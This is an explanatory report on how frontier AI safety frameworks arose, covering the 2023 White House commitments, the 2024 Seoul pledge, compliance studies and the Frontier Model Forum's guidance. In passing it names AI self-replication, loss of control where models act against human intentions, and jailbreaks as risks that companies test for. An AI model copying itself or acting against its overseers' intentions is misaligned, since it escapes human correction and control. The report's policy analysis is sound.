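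Companies have faced outside pressure from the beginning, from governments and others they depend on. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. By 2026 the pressure included law, which probably explains xAI's document better than imitation alone. Much of what xAI copied describes procedures in the code's own terms, as one would expect from a company that needed to show regulators it had covered each point.

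Professional norms spread through people who advise several companies or learn from the same experts. METR advised Anthropic on its first policy and later published example text for everyone. Anthropic also consulted researchers who were preparing a report on protecting model weights for RAND, an American policy research institute. Google DeepMind later described its security levels by reference to RAND's. Companies that signed the code have also met in a European Commission taskforce to discuss how to forecast capabilities and identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Future frameworks may therefore share wording on manipulation because the companies worked it out together, and it would be hard to tell this from copying by comparing the published texts.

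## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration to test new models for several of the dangers that frameworks now cover. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

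### What the companies promised

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments.

| Commitment | What companies agreed to do | Place in later safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new releases, with help from outside experts | Central, as evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum that shares information on risks and develops common standards | Minor |
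| 3. Weight security | Limit access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | Central, in 11 of the 12 frameworks METR compared |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | Minor, in some plans for dealing with jailbreaks |
| 5. Watermarking | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Not a standard part |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits and safety test results | Partial, since some companies promise to share results |
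| 7. Research on societal risks | Study bias, discrimination and privacy | Rare |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Not a standard part |

The commitments on red-teaming and securing model weights most closely resemble the later safety frameworks. Information sharing developed largely outside the frameworks, through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the commitments.

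The first commitment also includes a list of what to test for. Companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or obtain
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's ability to copy itself
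- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Much of the White House list reappeared in the frameworks, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's first policy also covered autonomous replication. Bias mostly dropped out, and only Nvidia and Cohere, which both signed the commitments in September 2023, list discrimination in their frameworks. Nuclear weapons, automated AI R&D and harmful manipulation are not on the White House list, so companies must have added them later or taken them from elsewhere.

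This overlap doesn't prove that the White House list shaped the frameworks. Anthropic was preparing its own policy with METR's advice at about the same time, and the same ideas could have gone into both documents.

The commitments also lack the "if-then" core of a safety framework. Companies promised to test their models and report the results, but not to do anything in particular if a test went badly. Larkspur could find that Heron gives novices real help with a biological weapon, report the finding and release Heron the same day without breaking any of the eight commitments. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but none of the numbered commitments turns this duty into a test that a model could fail.

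The commitments also included no way to check on the companies. On the day of the announcement, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

The wording changed when the second group signed in September. The July promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could have signed that version without taking on any duty to test them. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), uses the company's own most advanced model as the comparison, so it also covers companies behind the frontier. But it limits the list of dangers with the words "where relevant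 to the model's capabilities and use case", which leaves companies more room to decide what to test for.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It applies the indicators to 16 companies, making 480 judgements in total.

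The researchers counted only evidence that the companies had published, such as model cards, research papers, blog posts and safety frameworks. They gathered it up to 31 December 2024 and supplemented their reading with an AI search tool. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague.

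A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, so the company may still have kept it. Companies may have good reasons for not disclosing how they protect their model weights or what they tell governments. The scores therefore reflect both what companies did and how much they disclosed.

| Company | Signed | Forum member | Indicators met, of 30 | Score |
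|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | yes | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | yes | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | yes | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | yes | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | yes | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | yes | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | no | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | no | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | no | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | no | 14 | 47% |
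| Cohere | September 2023 | no | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | no | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | no | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | no | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | no | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | no | 4 | 13% |

The average was 53%. Apple had five months between signing and the end of the study, while every other company had more than 15. The scores shown here for Palantir and Scale AI come from Wang and colleagues' indicator table. Their text lists both companies at 37%, but the paper's averages match the higher scores in the table.

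Scores also varied widely between commitments. The last two columns below show the average indicator scores for Forum members and for other companies.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Weight security | 23% | 44% | 10% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 88% |
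| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |

Red-teaming and weight security, the two commitments closest to the later frameworks, had some of the weakest results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for testing all the dangers on the White House list. Amazon had described tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They were arguably more generous to Anthropic, because in explaining its credit they mentioned CBRN and national security but not self-replication or tool use.

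The average score for weight security is low, at either 17% or 23%. Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% in their text, which produces the lower average, and 100% in their table, which produces the higher one. At least ten companies scored zero in either case. Anthropic earned its point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy describes a programme for doing so, which means its framework counted as evidence that it was keeping an earlier promise to the government.

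The high score for watermarking is inflated by companies such as Anthropic, which made no audio or image models and received all four points by default. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

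### Why Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership may have helped companies keep their promises, since the Forum publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice. The study cannot establish this, because members also differed in other ways that could have raised their scores.

All six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the Forum. It scored 37%, below the September group's average of 44.6%. Signing early was evidently not enough for a high score, but one start-up is too little evidence to separate the effect of early signing from that of membership.

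The commitments also suited the first signatories better. The July text names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, whereas some later signatories did little model development and had few weights to protect. This can't explain the whole gap, because Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI built models as their main business and averaged only 39%.

Those three companies were much smaller than Google or Microsoft, which can afford large safety teams and people to document their work. But size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Anthropic scored higher than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all of them far larger, and Nvidia scored only 50%.

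Some of the gap comes from the scoring method. Amazon and Anthropic each received two points just for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for taking part in a body that shares information on risks. All six members have both points. Without these two indicators, members would average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, and the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

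The Forum's four founders averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 67%. The gap is consistent with membership improving companies' behaviour over time, but the founders may have cared more about safety from the start, which would also explain why they founded the Forum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

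A stronger test would compare the same companies before and after they joined the Forum. The study scored each company only once and counted evidence from as early as the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it was doing before it made any commitment. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how much the White House commitments changed what companies did.

### After the change of administration

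Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI "built on" the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Trump administration rescinded the order in early 2025, but this did not cancel the companies' own commitments.

Under the 2023 text, companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count. A company could now argue that the European and Californian rules on safety frameworks have replaced its promises on testing. That argument would be harder to make about its promise to support cancer research.

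In March 2025, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which cited the watchdog group The Midas Project. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour the commitments. In July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page linked the company's practices to several other pledges, including the 2024 Seoul commitments, but not to the 2023 White House ones.

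A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it was to tell whether a company had broken a commitment. Google released the model in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of the promise to publish reports for significant new models. Google called the accusation "inaccurate", as Fortune reported, and published a model card three weeks after the release. The commitment has no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report fulfilled it, even though people deciding whether to use the model at launch had no report to consult.

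The Trump administration later sought its own voluntary commitments. By July 2026 it was negotiating with companies over standards for releasing advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The talks led to the accord of 29 September 2026, which Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments.

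The new accord emphasizes independent audits more than the 2023 text did. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

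## The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance what they would do if a test went badly, which had not been part of the White House commitments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below those thresholds. The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, had first asked companies for their safety policies the previous autumn.

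### The Bletchley request

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same seven that had signed at the White House in July. All except Inflection published on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a review posted on the eve of the summit, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's replies best, Google DeepMind's much worse and Meta's far worse.

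On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies could contain. Six of its nine processes came from the White House commitments. The most important addition was "responsible capability scaling", the same if-then approach as in Anthropic's first policy, including preparations to pause. The government called the guide a "potential menu" and required nothing. It acknowledged that several companies were already scaling in this way, so it was promoting an existing practice.

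Parts of the guide were more demanding than the pledge that followed. It recommended thresholds precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. It also recommended that companies tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing the model. Its examples of what to test for included cyberattacks, manipulation, autonomous replication, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

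### What the companies promised in Seoul

The full text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments.

| Commitment | What companies promised | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessment | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which risks to assess |
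| II. Thresholds | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them | How much risk is intolerable |
| III. Safeguards | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV. Response | Set out what happens when a model meets a threshold, and do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep risk below that level | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
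| V. Improvement | Keep investing in better assessment and safeguards | How much to invest |
| VI. Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Who has the final say |
| VII. Transparency | Report publicly on how it carries out the commitments | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII. Outside involvement | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether to involve them |

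The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, from red-teaming to helping address society's greatest challenges. The Seoul commitments added a promise to publish, by a deadline, a document with thresholds and a procedure to follow if a model reaches them.

The commitments refer only to "severe risks" and don't name any particular danger, so the frameworks' shared attention to biological weapons and cyberattacks must have come from elsewhere. Companies were free to set other priorities. On the day of the summit, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing focus on misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight, in a statement included in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Cohere's later framework is closer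 to his statement than to other companies' lists of dangers.

The companies did not agree on how much risk is too much, or even on what a threshold should measure. A threshold could measure a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Larkspur and Quill, the invented companies that measure uplift against different baselines, could both keep the pledge and make opposite decisions about Heron.

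The wording also lets companies avoid some obligations. Commitments about models apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models are a year behind could argue that it has nothing to assess yet, though it would still be committed to producing a framework. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments leave out the British guide's advice to notify the authorities whenever a model reaches a threshold.

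### Who published a framework, and when

The frameworks were due by the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On 7 February the British government added four signatories, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

| Company | Joined the pledge | First published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
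| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge |
| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | May 2024 | By March 2025 |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 |

The last seven companies in the table had not yet published a framework when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reviewed the field in September 2024. METR had counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, and it counted the same twelve in December 2025.

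The signatories promised to do more than publish a document. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks is a rough check on commitments II and IV, because it records which ones have capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks have all three, the same six that contain all nine of METR's elements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the pledge, so by this measure the pledge led to at most three new frameworks with the core of what the signatories had promised. The check is somewhat too strict, since the pledge lets companies define thresholds by something other than capability.

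Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also tracked the White House commitments, similarly found that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the pledge. Its press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not, among those that fell short.

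Companies also had to implement the frameworks they wrote. By June 2026, two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating was based on its own answers to the institute's survey, not on an inspection.

### The signatories without a framework

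Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. METR listed six of them as having none and described the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because each had published something related.

| Company | Country | Joined | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | No published framework, June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | May 2024 | No published framework, June 2026 |
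| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No published framework, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No published framework, December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | No published framework, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No published framework, December 2025 |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of its existing AI governance, December 2025 |
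| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Safety framework for AI that runs on devices, December 2025 |

The entries for Mistral and Zhipu come from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 checks of both companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in June 2026, also reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had produced a framework. However, it relies partly on METR's list, so it adds little newer evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI.

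Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies give regulators a framework for their riskiest models. That would not fulfil the Seoul pledge, whose signatories promised to publish their frameworks.

Zhipu probably has the means to write a safety framework. It was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. It has also shown the kind of caution a framework is supposed to produce, delaying the release of its GLM-5.3 model's weights in August 2026 because of the risk of cyberattacks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. But without a framework, outsiders cannot tell what level of ability led to the delay, or whether Zhipu would do the same next time.

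### Whether the pledge caused the frameworks

The timing suggests the deadline mattered. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before Seoul. Nine more published in the next ten months, seven of them between September 2024 and March 2025, a period that included the Paris summit. No other company published its first framework during the rest of 2025. If companies had simply been growing more worried about their models, new frameworks would probably have kept appearing after the deadline, since the models kept improving.

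But the pledge cannot explain the frameworks' original design, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. For these three companies, it mostly turned an existing policy into a public promise. The summit's organisers took inspiration from the three frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The government announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the pledge as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

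Other pressures could account for some of the later frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that by January 2025 a draft of the EU code included a commitment to adopt a safety and security framework. This gave companies that sold models in Europe a second reason to write one. That explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta published a framework but then declined to sign the code. Magic published its framework in July 2024, seven months before it joined the pledge, which shows that a company could write one without having signed anything.

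In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference in California to speed up work on frameworks, and researchers from leading AI companies attended. The conference may have been one of the ways the pledge worked, because companies with a deadline to prepare a document could compare approaches there.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, two major Chinese developers that did not sign, still had none in June 2026. But none of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published one either, so signing made no visible difference within China. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu, a signatory, and Alibaba the same grade for frameworks, a D-, and said that both ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

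The pledge may still have influenced developers that did not sign it. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, found that their language on red-teaming, transparency and internal safety structures closely resembled the Seoul text. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" give early warning and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk, much like a capability threshold with a safety margin below it.

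The pledge probably led several companies to publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have, and a few to publish one at all. The evidence that it shaped what they wrote is much weaker. Governments asked every signatory for thresholds and conditions for stopping, which gave wider authority to a structure that three companies were already using, but they let each company choose which dangers to cover.

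### No one enforces the pledge

The Seoul text names no body to check whether companies keep their promises and no penalty for breaking them. A company that missed the Paris deadline risked only criticism. Companies that did publish a safety framework may still be hard to hold to it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, 2025) concludes that vague wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment.

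There was already reason to doubt the commitments when the companies signed them. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so. Computer Weekly cited that report in *AI Seoul Summit* and asked the British government when it would make commitments mandatory. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said before Bletchley that companies should not be "marking their own homework", yet the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and decide whether it had met them.

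Nobody has the authority to settle disputes over the commitments, and this mattered more once companies began to revise their frameworks. Signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could defend dropping its unconditional promise to pause by citing another part of the text, which lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain why. A critic could answer that the promise not to proceed was the purpose of the pledge, so a company cannot drop it by revising its framework.

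Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, described it as a foundation for national laws. On this view, the pledge is weakly enforced and so should be treated as a first step, since legislators can more easily require a document that many companies have already agreed to write. The European Union and California have since required one. Britain, which had originally asked for the policies, moved more slowly. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that its government had yet to introduce them.

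## How the Frontier Model Forum turns company practice into shared guidance

The Seoul commitments let each company choose which risks its framework would cover. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on that choice, reflecting a view its members largely share. The guidance gives reasons for limiting frameworks to a few severe risks and tests for deciding which ones to include.

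### Members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. It still had these six members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, congressional testimony by its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules, as they stood in June 2025, require a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year or more, so a company can qualify even if several newer models outperform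 its own.

Under these rules, a company needs something close to a safety framework before it can join. The Forum therefore selects for some of the practices that the study measured, which is another reason for caution about members' average score of 74.4% on the White House commitments, compared with 40.7% for other signatories.

Members' fees fund the Forum, whose revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). That pays for only a small staff, so most of the technical knowledge has to come from members and outside experts. The Forum is a business association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code and has a policy against lobbying. Each member has one board seat, and four of the six board members listed in the report worked in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

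### From private discussion to publication

The Forum's work on biology shows most clearly how company practice becomes guidance. Members' own biosafety specialists meet regularly with outside experts to discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. These meetings informed three issue briefs, which are short papers on a single subject:

- In December 2024 the Forum sorted biological safety evaluations by the method they use and the area of biology they cover, which gave companies common names for their tests.
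- In March 2025 it proposed three levels of disclosure for the results. Companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private.
- In May 2025 it described a "core biosafety threshold" on which the industry was starting to agree, with initial guidance on using evidence to decide whether a model has reached it.

Members also exchange information that they don't publish. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks, about attempts by outsiders to break into models or tamper with them, and about signs of dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology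 or cybersecurity that could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker. It planned to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum.

Companies may use what they learn this way only for listed safety purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief on information channels lists work on a company's own governance framework as one of them. One member's confidential test results could therefore lead another member to change its framework, and readers comparing the published frameworks couldn't trace the change to its source.

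The Forum also helps pay for the tests by running the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropies set up in 2023. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Safety teams and regulators can use it to assess whether a model could supply the laboratory judgement that a novice lacks. The Forum's guidance and grants reinforce each other, because companies find it easier to include a danger in their frameworks once someone has built a test for it.

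### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list contains 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports published through July 2026. The table shows those most relevant to safety frameworks, plus one later document.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | *Components of Safety Frameworks* | The parts of a framework |
| February 2025 | *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | Setting thresholds |
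| April 2025 | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Testing for dangerous abilities |
| May 2025 | *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | A shared threshold for biology |
| 18 June 2025 | *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* | Which dangers to include |
| 30 June 2025 | *Frontier Mitigations* | Safeguards |
| August 2025 | *Third-Party Assessments* | Review by outsiders |
| January 2026 | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Overseeing models by reading their reasoning |
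| February 2026 | *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks* | Cyberattacks within frameworks |
| June 2026 | *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* | Securing models that act on their own |
| November 2026 | *Jailbreak Rating Framework* | Scoring the severity of cyber jailbreaks |

The first seven cover most of the headings that METR looks for in a framework. But they were published too late to explain why members' frameworks first included those headings. The three earliest frameworks predate anything the Forum published on the subject. It issued its brief on thresholds three days before the Paris deadline, and all the technical reports came later. Of the seven, only the brief on components could have been much help to companies writing a first framework for that deadline. The others more likely influenced revisions and how companies carry out their policies.

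Newer documents are more specific. The June 2026 brief, as Meserole summarised it, divides the security of an AI agent into four layers: the model, the software built around it, the environment in which it runs, and the outside tools it can use. Failures in the model and its surrounding software are hard to predict, so it is better to set firm limits on the damage an agent can do in the environment and the tools.

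The rating framework of November 2026 comes closest to a common measurement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. If Larkspur and Quill, the two invented companies, found the same jailbreak, they could use the scores to check whether they considered it equally serious. The scores would mean little unless different assessors reached similar ratings, and the Forum is still testing whether they do.

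The publications also show which dangers the Forum has worked on most. Six of the 23 titles up to July 2026 mention biology or CBRN, and none mentions loss of control or automated AI R&D. The closest is the brief on monitoring a model's reasoning, which could help people notice that a model is pursuing aims of its own. Titles are only a rough guide, since the general reports can address these dangers too. But the Forum's programmes on particular dangers also cover only biology and cybersecurity.

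### Why frameworks cover only a few dangers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the shared threat model. It notes that many developers already have broader policies for managing ordinary risks. Frameworks cover dangers that those policies may not handle, because the harm would be extreme and companies have to prepare before the relevant capability exists. Keeping the list of these dangers short lets a company concentrate its effort where a mistake would do the most harm.

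The Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- **Marginal risk:** the model adds danger beyond what similarly effective tools, such as search engines, already provide.
- **Severity and scale:** the harm could seriously injure many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** someone can describe a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
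- **Speed or irreversibility:** the harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, which leaves little time to react.

Help with a biological weapon fits all four. A chatbot that gives discriminatory answers could affect many people, but its developer can usually notice the pattern and correct the model, so under the Forum's reasoning, ordinary policies would cover that problem.

The Forum found "emerging" consensus on three groups of dangers: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third group covers both loss of control, where models act against human intentions, and automated AI R&D, where models rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework included at least two of the three groups, but the consensus was incomplete even among six companies. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered only biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

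All six members had chosen which dangers to cover before the Forum published these tests, so the tests mostly explain an existing list. The companies' agreement with these reasons is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, though the reasons may still be right. The Forum also pointed out that governments worldwide generally recognise these dangers, whereas views of other AI risks may vary with culture. That is a good reason to expect agreement on the list, but it is little help in judging which dangers are most likely to occur.

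The credibility test is the hardest for an unfamiliar danger to pass, because developers can't assess a path to harm that hasn't been described. The Forum says some developers look for new risks by studying how people use their models and consulting experts in other fields, then apply the same four tests to what they find. These searches may produce few risks to test, since no company in SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks scored above 10% for its methods of finding unknown risks.

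Companies that agree on the tests can still apply very different standards. The Forum's economic measure of severe harm starts at tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI's starts at hundreds of billions. Members also disagreed about the baseline for judging added risk. Anthropic used a fixed date in 2023 for its first assessment of a model, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with whatever tools were available at the time. The Forum warned that moving baselines can allow gradual "risk creep", but did not settle which baseline to use.

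### How much influence the guidance has

The most direct evidence that a company used the Forum's work is a footnote citing it in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework. Google helped found the Forum, so it may partly be citing guidance it helped write. OpenAI credits "industry best practices", which is too vague to show whether it used the Forum's publications.

Members' frameworks resemble the Forum's list more than other companies' frameworks do. In METR's comparison, five of the six members cover automated AI R&D, but only one of the six non-members, Magic, does. However, Google DeepMind had included AI research in its framework a year before the Forum published its list, and members' models are generally more advanced, which gives them more reason to worry about AI that improves itself. The pattern is at least as consistent with the Forum recording its members' views as with the Forum changing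 them. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, which is not in any of the three groups, so members can go beyond the list.

The Forum has submitted comments to several US government consultations, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, hosts Forum material on information sharing. Neither fact shows that officials adopted the Forum's advice. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), lists the members' agreement as evidence of how companies share information about threats.

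Formal standards could give the Forum's ideas more weight. INCITS, an American committee that writes information technology standards, is developing a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, with cyberattacks and biological threats as its leading examples. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes Meserole supporting the project and lists him as moderator of a conference session on it. He described the work to Congress as an effort to standardise safety frameworks. The committee has invited governments, academics and civil society to take part, so the result may differ from what the Forum's members would have written alone.

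### Companies writing their own rules

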